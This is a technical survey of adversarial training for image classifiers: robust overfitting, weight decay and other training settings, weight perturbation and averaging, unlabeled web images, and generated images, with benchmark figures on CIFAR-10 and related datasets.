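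No classifier can avoid this conflict. In 5% of inputs, the strong feature is wrong and only the weak ones point to the label. A classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs is wrong on only 1% of them, so it follows the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like one of these cases with the opposite label, so the classifier gets it wrong at least four fifths of the time. The strong feature is right in 95% of inputs, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most one fifth of 95%, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this task, which gives 76% for a classifier with 96% accuracy. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

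Accuracy and robustness may not conflict for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of house-number photographs and part of ImageNet were more than twice the usual perturbation limit apart, except for a handful of noisy examples. At that distance, the regions of permitted changes around images of different classes don't overlap, so some classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) restates the conclusion that the two goals need not conflict if the classes are far enough apart.

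But proving that such a classifier exists doesn't show how to find it from 50,000 training images. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and will lose that accuracy when training makes those features useless.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) instead attributes the trade-off to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer for every permitted change, even where the true class probabilities differ from one point to the next. Under the paper's alternative definition, the network must match the true probabilities at the altered image too, so a perfectly accurate model is also robust. The paper acknowledges that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are limited. Both replies argue that the loss of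 clean accuracy in today's robust networks is not inevitable.

### Robust overfitting

Limited data also lead to overfitting during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout. They trained for 200 passes through the data and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after 100 passes and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, test accuracy under 10-step PGD jumped to 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling.

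Robust overfitting is a decline in a network's accuracy on adversarial test examples as adversarial training continues. Rice and colleagues found it on every dataset they tried. Ordinary training rarely causes a similar decline, and developers usually continue it for as long as is practical.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
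| House numbers (SVHN), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline and made the peak lower. Larger networks reached a higher peak but also declined. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, covering part of each image, blending pairs of images, and adding unlabeled images. Only adding unlabeled images did significantly better than early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in the run.

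Zhang and colleagues had already used early stopping for TRADES. Their code cuts the learning rate after 75 passes through the training data and ends training one pass later. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES train to the end, its accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They then stopped plain adversarial training early too, and it reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training.

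Both groups in this comparison used the test images to choose when to stop training, which can inflate a result. The effect seems small, since Rice and colleagues got 53.1% with a smaller network when they used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, and 53.3% when they used the test images.

Under AutoAttack, Rice and colleagues' network later had 53.42% robust accuracy and the TRADES network had 53.08%. Both networks have 34 layers, but Rice and colleagues' is twice as wide, so these figures don't show that the two methods are equally good. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on one architecture, with early stopping for both. Under a mixture of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and MultiTargeted, plain adversarial training had 50.80% robust accuracy and TRADES had 51.91%.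 This difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs of plain training (a standard deviation of 0.23 points). But raising the training attack's limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 brought plain training to 51.81%, nearly equal to TRADES, with slightly higher clean accuracy.

### How settings change the ranking

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, explained how the two groups could reach opposite conclusions. They listed the training settings of 21 published methods and found little agreement. Passes through the data ranged from 30 to 300, and batch sizes from 32 to 256 images. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update.

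Weight decay mattered most. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers, each ten times the standard width. All the runs used early stopping.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.43% | not reported |
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES beats plain adversarial training by about two points of robust accuracy when both use the same weight decay. But Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training. With those two settings, plain adversarial training is 1.25 points ahead. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three weight decay values, so a developer who tunes a network on such images could easily miss a loss of almost six points in robust accuracy.

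The other settings had smaller effects, except for the update rule. Replacing the usual rule, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered the robust accuracy of a smaller network from 48.51% to 44.04%. Slightly softening the labels added between half a point and one point on most networks, but Pang and colleagues recommend care because softened labels can also mask gradients.

The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong. In one comparison on WideResNet-34-10, MART had 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD, ahead of TRADES at 56.33% and plain adversarial training at 56.10%. Under AutoAttack, MART came last at 51.10%, behind TRADES at 53.08% and plain adversarial training at 52.60%. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to cause mild gradient masking, which weak attacks don't overcome.

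Pang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they weakened the training attack by ending it early on some images. Clean accuracy rose by four points and accuracy under PGD barely changed, so the method appeared not to reduce robustness. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two points.

### Perturbing the weights

If robust overfitting is the main obstacle, preventing it should work better than stopping training before it begins, because an early-stopped network has learned less from its training images. In one run, the early-stopped network was robust on about 60% of those images, compared with about 80% for a network trained to the end.

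Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, looked at how quickly the adversarial loss rises when the weights change a little. Before the best moment in training, the loss stayed nearly flat around the current weights. Afterward, it rose more and more steeply as the gap between training and test robustness widened. They also found flatter surroundings in every improved method they examined, including TRADES and early stopping. They therefore trained for flatness directly, by attacking the weights as well as the images:

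1. Build adversarial examples for a batch of images as usual.
2. Change the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. The change to each layer may be at most 0.5% of the size of that layer's weights.
3. Compute the gradient for the update at these altered weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

The extra step adds about 8% to training time. Random changes to the weights didn't help, because small ones hardly raise the loss and large ones disrupt training.

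| WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack | Without weight perturbation | With weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |

The two models in each pair in the table have the same network size, and each is taken from the best checkpoint of its run, so neither size nor early stopping explains the gain. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was weaker than AutoAttack in all six cases, as expected when gradients are informative.

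The explanation is less certain than the result. The loss was flattest around the weights of an early-stopped network, but that network was not the most robust, so flatness alone does not ensure the highest robustness. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight perturbations raise the best robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lower it, and it attributes most of the benefit to suppressing robust overfitting. Consistent with this, weight perturbation raised a smaller network's accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%, a much larger gain than at the best checkpoint.

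### Averaging the weights and combining the gains

Weight averaging is simpler. Training proceeds as usual, but after every update the computer also adjusts a second copy of the weights:

new average = τ × old average + (1 − τ) × current weights

With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Only this second copy is used for classification. Gowal and colleagues found that it stayed near its peak robustness for about 25 passes through the data, so exactly when training stops matters less. They suspect that averaging and weight perturbation have much the same effect.

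Averaging was one of many changes they tested. They trained more than 150 networks, usually altering one setting at a time. Their baseline was a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 images, using plain adversarial training with early stopping.

| Change to the baseline | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of ten runs) | 50.80% | |
| 34 layers and twice the width | 52.91% | +2.11 |
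| Weight averaging, τ = 0.995 | 52.10% | +1.30 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | +1.11 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 51.68% | +0.88 |
| A smooth unit (SiLU) instead of ReLU | 51.40% | +0.60 |
| 16 attack steps in training instead of 10 | 51.31% | +0.51 |
| 400 passes through the data instead of 200 | 50.16% | −0.64 |
| Gradual (cosine) learning-rate schedule | 47.49% | −3.31 |
| No weight decay | 45.74% | −5.06 |

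The smaller gains are uncertain because Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each changed setting and kept the one that did better on held-out images, while the baseline is an average of ten networks. Choosing the better of two could account for a few tenths of a point.

None of these changes adds much more than two points of robust accuracy, and the wrong schedule or weight decay lowers it by more than any of them raises it. The gains do accumulate when the changes are combined. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES, weight averaging, the smooth unit and a larger network, WideResNet-34-20, and reached 56.86% under AutoAttack. A network with 70 layers and over 40% more weights reached 57.20%, only 0.34 points more.

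### Where the fourteen points came from

Almost all of the fourteen-point gain is possible without a larger network. Mądry and colleagues' network is a WideResNet-34-10. The leaderboard's best network trained without added images has the same depth but twice the width, and it reaches 58.09%. The same method reaches 57.30% with a WideResNet-34-10, so doubling the width added 0.8 points. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses another method and reaches 58.04% at the original size.

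The next table breaks down the gain at that size. The three middle figures for plain training and TRADES are from Pang and colleagues, and the one for weight perturbation is from Wu and colleagues.

| WideResNet-34-10, no added images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Released network of Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | |
| Plain training with early stopping, weight decay 0.0002 | 48.72% | 4.7 |
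| The same with weight decay 0.0005 | 52.19% | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 53.83% | 1.6 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.17% | 2.3 |
| Best leaderboard entry of this size | 58.04% | 1.9 |

The gain from each step is approximate, because the groups used different code and the gains depend on the order of the changes. Still, about eight of the fourteen points came from giving the 2018 method a better weight decay and stopping its training earlier, and about six came from new methods.

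Progress without added images has also slowed. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% in October 2020, and the best entry without added images in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard is less than one point higher. All 37 networks ranked above it use added images, either collected or generated.

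## Unlabeled images: the two papers of 2019

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave an early theoretical reason to expect added images to make a network more robust. They started from the gap, described earlier, between a CIFAR-10 network's robustness on training images and on test images. Its clean accuracy on test images was still about 87%, so 50,000 training images were enough for accuracy on new images but not for robustness. The researchers asked whether robustness needs more examples than accuracy does, and worked out the answer for an artificial task.

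### Robust learning in the Gaussian model

In this task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

x = y × μ + noise

μ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each number. The two classes therefore form two round clouds, centered on μ and −μ. A simple learner multiplies each example by its label, which moves both clouds onto μ, and takes the average:

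w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / n

It then uses w as the weights of a linear classifier, like the cat-and-dog classifier in the first section.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rescaled the task so that n₀ labeled examples are enough for a useful clean accuracy. They gave μ a length of √d and set σ² = √(n₀d). Robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of ε then takes more examples, by a factor of about

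ε² × √(d/n₀)

up to constants and a logarithm. Suppose that ε = 0.1, d is ten million and n₀ = 10. The factor is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. If every entry of μ is +1 or −1, the noise in each number is 100 times larger than the signal, and the attacker can shift each number by a tenth of the signal. Carmon and colleagues give a formula for the error of a linear classifier in this task, which leads to the following accuracies.

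| Labeled examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 6% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99.99% |

Reaching 84% robust accuracy takes about 126 examples, almost 13 times as many as reaching 84% clean accuracy.

The gap comes from the noise in the weights. After ten examples, each entry of w contains a signal of 1 and noise of about 32. On an unaltered input, the noise mostly cancels over ten million entries, while the small signals add up. Under attack the noise doesn't cancel, because the attacker gains ε|wᵢ| from every weight, whether it is signal or noise. More examples shrink the noise and so reduce the attacker's gain.

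A cleverer learner might need fewer examples than this one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better when d is large enough. Their proof draws the entries of μ at random and considers the best possible guess of μ given the examples. If every entry of that guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given what the learner has seen, the two classes now look the same, so any classifier is wrong half the time. In Carmon and colleagues' version, this happens almost always when the number of examples is at most

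n₀ × ε² × √(d/n₀) / (8 log d)

In the example, the bound is 100/129, or 0.78 training examples, so it rules out nothing. With the same ε and n₀, it exceeds the ten examples needed for clean accuracy only when d is above about three billion. When d is ten million, the gap in the table is therefore shown only for averaging, and the theorem doesn't exclude a better method.

Experiments on real images agree with the theory. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as images were added.

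The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second artificial task, every number in the input is +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so robustness needs no additional examples. MNIST's black-and-white digits are close to this case, and building a thresholding layer into the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to be robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

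### Why partly wrong labels are enough

Photographs are easy to collect from the web, but labeling them by hand is expensive. In 2019, two groups, led by Carmon and Uesato, independently proposed using unlabeled images in adversarial training. Both groups used an ordinary classifier to label the images. These pseudo-labels are sometimes wrong, and it isn't obvious that a network trained on them can learn anything the classifier hadn't already learned.

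The Gaussian task shows how it can. The learner first trains on its ten labeled examples, which gives a classifier that is right 84% of the time. This classifier assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabeled input, and the learner multiplies each input by its pseudo-label and averages as before. An input with a correct pseudo-label contributes +μ, and one with a wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ. The average is therefore

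w = (0.84 − 0.16) × μ + averaged noise = 0.68 × μ + averaged noise

The wrong labels shrink the signal to 0.68 of its length but don't change its direction. The predictions of a two-class linear classifier depend only on the direction of w, because multiplying all the weights by 0.68 doesn't change the sign of any score. Each added input also reduces the noise. About 270 unlabeled inputs and the ten labeled ones reach the same 84% robust accuracy as 126 labeled examples. If the first classifier had been right only 50% of the time, there would have been no signal, and at 60% the signal would have shrunk to 0.2 of its length, so the learner would have needed 25 times as many inputs as with correct labels.

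The first classifier's mistakes depend on the noise, because it errs on exactly those inputs where the noise leads to the wrong label. But this dependence affects only one direction out of ten million, the one along which the first classifier measures its inputs. Carmon and colleagues proved that the method still works, and that the number of unlabeled inputs it needs is only a constant factor larger than the number of labeled ones they replace. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result with a single labeled example, in a version of the task where one example is enough for high clean accuracy.

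Irrelevant inputs do more damage. If only half of the unlabeled inputs belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, the signal halves again, so the learner needs four times as many inputs in total.

### The two training methods

Carmon and colleagues called their method robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, without adversarial examples.
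2. Use it to give every unlabeled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets of images with a loss that rewards robustness.

The first classifier doesn't need to be robust, because it is used only on unaltered images. It was 96.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, far better than any adversarially trained network. In the third step, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the unlabeled images. There were ten times as many unlabeled images as labeled ones, so each unlabeled image had a tenth of the weight of a labeled one.

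Uesato and colleagues called their method unsupervised adversarial training and tested three versions. The version with fixed targets uses pseudo-labels as robust self-training does, but with the original loss of Mądry and colleagues. The version with online targets penalizes the difference between the current network's outputs on an unlabeled image and on an altered copy, without using pseudo-labels. The third version, UAT++, combines the two and worked best.

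The main difference between robust self-training and UAT++ is the loss on an image x with label or pseudo-label ŷ:

robust self-training: −log p_ŷ(x) + 6 × KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

UAT++: −log p_ŷ(x′) + 5 × KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

x′ is the altered image, and KL measures how far the output moves under attack, as in TRADES. Robust self-training checks the label on the unaltered image, and UAT++ checks it on the altered one. (For labeled images, the robust self-training loss is exactly the TRADES loss.)

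The KL term needs no label, so it can be used alone on unlabeled images, but both teams found that this works less well than training with pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues' network reached 56.5% robust accuracy with the KL term alone, compared with 62.5% with pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues also had to treat the output on the unaltered image as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the network learned to assign equal probability to all ten classes for every unlabeled image, which makes the term zero, and its accuracy on test images stayed close to chance.

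The gain in robustness disappears if the third step is ordinary training. When Carmon and colleagues trained on the same images and pseudo-labels without adversarial examples, clean accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was 0%.

### Choosing the images

Both teams took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its creators had gathered them by typing nouns into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a small part of this collection that people labeled by hand. Most of the other pictures show none of the ten classes, so each team wrote a program to select suitable pictures.

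Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words. They trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and an eleventh for "none of these", using a million random pictures from the collection as examples of the eleventh. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other pictures with 93.8% accuracy. They then took the 50,000 pictures it most confidently assigned to each of the ten classes, 500,000 in all, though many of those assigned to the frog and deer classes showed something else.

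Uesato and colleagues kept only pictures found by searching for the name of a class or one of its subtypes, such as a breed of dog. This left about two million pictures, half of them from searches for dogs and only about 50,000 from searches for deer or frogs. They ranked these by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which cannot reject pictures that belong to no class, and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 suitable pictures, so they filled out the largest set with duplicates.

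A selection program can also pick up copies of the test images, which would inflate the results, so both teams removed near-duplicates of them. In an earlier version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues had removed only exact copies, and robust accuracy was about 0.5 to 2 points higher.

The two teams got opposite results from 500,000 images. For Carmon and colleagues, the first 100,000 brought about half the gain of the full set, so more images continued to help, though less and less. Uesato and colleagues measured the following with a 34-layer network under a strong attack:

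| Unlabeled images added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |

Uesato and colleagues blamed the drop in robust accuracy on irrelevant pictures in their largest set. That is plausible, since they had to choose 50,000 deer from a small supply, while Carmon and colleagues could search 65.8 million pictures. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. In a test with a smaller network, Carmon and colleagues replaced half of their added images with random ones from the collection, and robust accuracy still rose noticeably. When they replaced all of them, the gain disappeared but there was no loss. The largest set used by Uesato and colleagues, with 500,000 images, left their network 3.6 points less robust than TRADES without any added images.

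The duplicates and the length of training may both have contributed. Uesato and colleagues noticed that their networks had low robust accuracy even on the larger training sets themselves, which means the networks had not finished learning those sets. The weighting is an unlikely cause, because both teams gave the labeled and unlabeled images about equal total weight. Neither team tested the other's selection of images, which would have been the most direct check.

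Adding unlabeled images slows training, even when the images help. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) looks for ways to use fewer of them, and credits Carmon and colleagues with introducing semi-supervised adversarial training.

### How much the labels matter

SVHN allows a direct comparison of pseudo-labels with real ones because its 73,000 core training images and about 531,000 extra images are all labeled. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra images, assigned pseudo-labels, and trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

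| SVHN training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Core images only | 75.3% |
| Core images and extra images with pseudo-labels | 86.0% |
| Core images and extra images with real labels | 86.4% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their labels and by 11.1 points with them. But this was an easy test for pseudo-labels, because only 1.6% of them were wrong.

Uesato and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with far fewer labels. Under a 20-step attack, their best network trained on 4,000 labeled images had 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 images without labels raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. Pseudo-labels therefore gave about 94% of the improvement that true labels did. The paper's figure of 97.6% matches the ratio of the two final accuracies, a calculation that makes pseudo-labels look closer to true labels.

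They also deliberately introduced errors into the pseudo-labels in two tests, using 4,000 labeled images and 16,000 pseudo-labeled ones. In the first test, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and it had fallen by less than ten points when half were wrong. The second test was more realistic because the errors came from classifiers trained on too few images, which tend to repeat the same mistakes. Robust accuracy was nearly flat as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points higher than for a network trained without the unlabeled images.

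Such errors hurt ordinary training much more. When weak classifiers produced the pseudo-labels, each additional point of label error lowered clean accuracy by about 0.78 points.

Uesato and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most of an adversarially trained network's failures under attack are on pictures it recognizes when they are unaltered. To avoid these failures, the network needs to learn to give the same answer throughout the permitted region around a picture. A deer with the pseudo-label "horse" still helps it learn this, because training pushes it to answer "horse" everywhere in the region. The wrong label makes the network worse at recognizing deer, but the 4,000 correct labels limit this damage.

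Carmon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by discarding labels from CIFAR-10. With 8,000 labels and the unlabeled images, their network was about as robust as the best network trained on all 50,000 labels, and with 2,000 it was only two points behind. They point out that this experiment is flawed because the program that selected the unlabeled images had learned from all 50,000 labels. A team with only 2,000 labels would have had to select its images with a worse program.

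### The gain under stronger attacks

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, robust self-training reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Carmon and colleagues measured 55.4% robust accuracy for the published TRADES network under the same attack, a form of PGD with 40 steps and five restarts. Because many other claimed improvements failed, the comparison needs a well-trained baseline. Carmon and colleagues also trained their own architecture using TRADES and early stopping without the added images. It reached 54.1%, so the images added about eight points. Robust accuracy declined late in training without the added images, but not with them. Rice and colleagues later described this kind of decline as robust overfitting.

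Altering the existing training images helped less than adding new ones. Covering a random square of each training image raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2% in a network trained without early stopping, but a more elaborate set of automatic alterations had no effect.

Uesato and colleagues used a much stronger test, the MultiTargeted attack. For each wrong class t, it searches for the change that minimizes

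z_y − z_t

where z_y and z_t are the logits of the correct class and of class t. It took 200 steps from each of 20 starting points for each of the nine wrong classes, or 36,000 steps per image. They also reported a 20-step attack, to allow comparison with earlier work.

| Network | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 layers, no added images | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, 34 layers, 200,000 added images | 62.18% | 53.35% |
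| UAT++, 106 layers, 200,000 added images | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With 34 layers, UAT++ beats TRADES by 5.07 points under the weak attack and by 0.77 points under the strong one. More than four fifths of the apparent gain came from images whose adversarial examples the weak attack had missed. (The UAT++ network is slightly narrower, which may have cost it a few tenths of a point.)

The 106-layer network leads by 3.72 points under MultiTargeted, and most of that lead appeared only when the network became deeper. The added images may still have contributed, because a larger training set may need a larger network before it helps. But Uesato and colleagues did not train a 106-layer network without added images, so their results can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of depth.

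They looked for gradient masking and found little. The deepest network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA, an attack that doesn't use gradients, and 61.10% under ordinary PGD with many restarts. On a few of the images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, PGD ended at different losses from different starting points, which suggests that the loss there has several peaks.

AutoAttack later gave every network the same test. The table also includes a network from another 2019 paper, which used ImageNet instead of unlabeled images.

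| CIFAR-10 network | Claimed robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.61% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Robust self-training | 62.5% | 59.53% |

Under AutoAttack, the claimed accuracy of UAT++ fell by only 0.27 points, because its developers had already used a strong attack. That of robust self-training fell by three points. More restarts of the original attack would not have revealed this drop, since going from five restarts to twenty lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points. TRADES also lost accuracy under AutoAttack, so robust self-training still leads it by 6.5 points. It leads the better-tuned TRADES network of Pang and colleagues, which reached 53.83%, by 5.7 points. Robust self-training used a network with fewer layers than either, so network size doesn't explain its lead.

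Under the 20-step attack used for TRADES, robust self-training scored 63.1% and UAT++ scored 63.65%. Under AutoAttack, robust self-training is 3.5 points ahead. The difference in loss functions may not account for the whole gap, because the teams also chose different images, network shapes and batch sizes. RobustBench lists the UAT++ entry as a 28-layer network, but its clean accuracy of 86.46% is the one that Uesato and colleagues report for 106 layers.

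Carmon and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on any attack. They trained networks with and without the unlabeled images for randomized smoothing, the method that certifies individual images. At ℓ∞ = 2/255, a much smaller limit than usual, adding the unlabeled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

### Adversarial pre-training

A few months before the two papers on unlabeled images, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika tried using labeled images from a different dataset in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). They shrank ImageNet's images to 32 by 32 pixels and adversarially trained a network to classify them into 1,000 classes. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data, with small weight updates. The first stage had to use untargeted attacks, because targeted attacks or ordinary training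 made the final network only slightly more robust.

Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 24.3% to 33.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so the improvement might have come from seeing more pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. To check this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy was only 1.04 points lower. They also froze every layer of the ImageNet-trained network except the last, and trained only that layer on CIFAR-10. This gave 46.6% robust accuracy, slightly more than Mądry and colleagues had achieved by training a whole network. Much of what makes a network robust on one set of photographs therefore carries over to another.

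The improvement of 11.6 points overstates the benefit of pre-training, for two reasons. First, Marius Mosbach, who had re-tested logit pairing, attacked the CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and its accuracy on 1,000 test images fell to 52.9%. The network's 54.92% accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set is consistent with this, given his small sample. Second, the baseline was poorly tuned. Gowal and colleagues later got 50.80% from the same architecture with plain adversarial training and early stopping, under a similarly strong attack. Pre-training improves on that result by about four points.

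### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took the collection offline. Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, had found racist and misogynistic labels in it, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 pictures had the same racial slur as their label, and that the collection also included sexual photographs taken without the subjects' consent.

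The creators, Bill Freeman, Antonio Torralba and Rob Fergus, apologized and asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. They explained in a statement, reproduced by The Next Web (2020), that they had automatically taken the search words from the nouns in WordNet, a dictionary database. They did not try to clean the collection, because it was too large to inspect by hand and people have trouble recognizing the content of such small pictures.

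The offensive labels did not directly affect the two robustness papers. Carmon and colleagues never used the search words, and Uesato and colleagues used only those for the ten classes. But both teams had published the images they selected from the withdrawn collection for others to train on. A researcher who honors the creators' request can't repeat either CIFAR-10 experiment exactly. CIFAR-10, which is still the field's main test, also comes from that collection, though people labeled its images separately.

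## Generated images and larger models

The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images removed the photographs that the most robust networks of the time depended on. Gowal, Qin and colleagues had trained some of their 2020 networks with photographs from that collection. RobustBench lists the largest, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, at 65.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 57.20% for the same network trained without the photographs. Network size mattered less than the photographs, as a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights reached 62.80% with them.

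A year later, Gowal and others at DeepMind closed this gap without outside photographs. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) added a million images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and reached 64.20%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used 100 million such images and reached 66.11%.

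### Why generated images help

The method resembles the robust self-training of 2019, but the added images come from a generative model trained on the 50,000 originals instead of from the web. An ordinary classifier again supplies the pseudo-labels, and the new network minimizes

α × (worst-case loss on original images) + (1 − α) × (worst-case loss on generated images)

where the share α of original images is a setting to tune.

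Generated images help, even though the generative model was trained only on images that the robust network could also use, because adversarial training makes poor use of 50,000 images. In a simplified example, cats are points on a line from 0 to 10, and an attacker can move a point by 1. Training on cats at 2, 5 and 8 trains a network to answer "cat" from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 7 to 9, but the loss doesn't penalize it for answering "dog" at 3.5. If it does answer "dog" there, an attacker can fool it by moving a new cat from 3 to 3.5. If the generative model produces a point at 3.5 and the ordinary classifier labels it "cat", training on that point closes the gap between 3 and 4. The labeled point passes on what the other two models learned from the original photographs about where images tend to lie and which class they belong to.

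Gowal and colleagues proved that a network of unlimited size could become as robust by training on generated images as it would with unlimited real data, under three conditions. The classifier that labels the generated images must label all realistic images correctly. The generator must never produce an adversarial example for that classifier, since it would get the wrong label. The generator must also have some chance of producing images in every region where realistic images lie. Most of the generated images can be unrealistic under these conditions, but a network of limited size has to use its capacity on realistic images, so the quality of the generator matters in practice.

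They tested the idea with a very crude generator. For each class, they compressed the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each, fitted a Gaussian distribution, and drew 100,000 samples. The samples are colored blurs, yet adding them raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. This gain is weak evidence at best, because it is only a little over twice the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.39 points) and is the best result from several mixing proportions. Better generators gave gains too large to be due to chance.

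| Source of a million added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (an autoencoder) | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN (an adversarial generator) | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 (an adversarial generator) | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of features that another network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. It doesn't fully predict how useful generated images are for adversarial training, since StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but training on its images adds less robustness.

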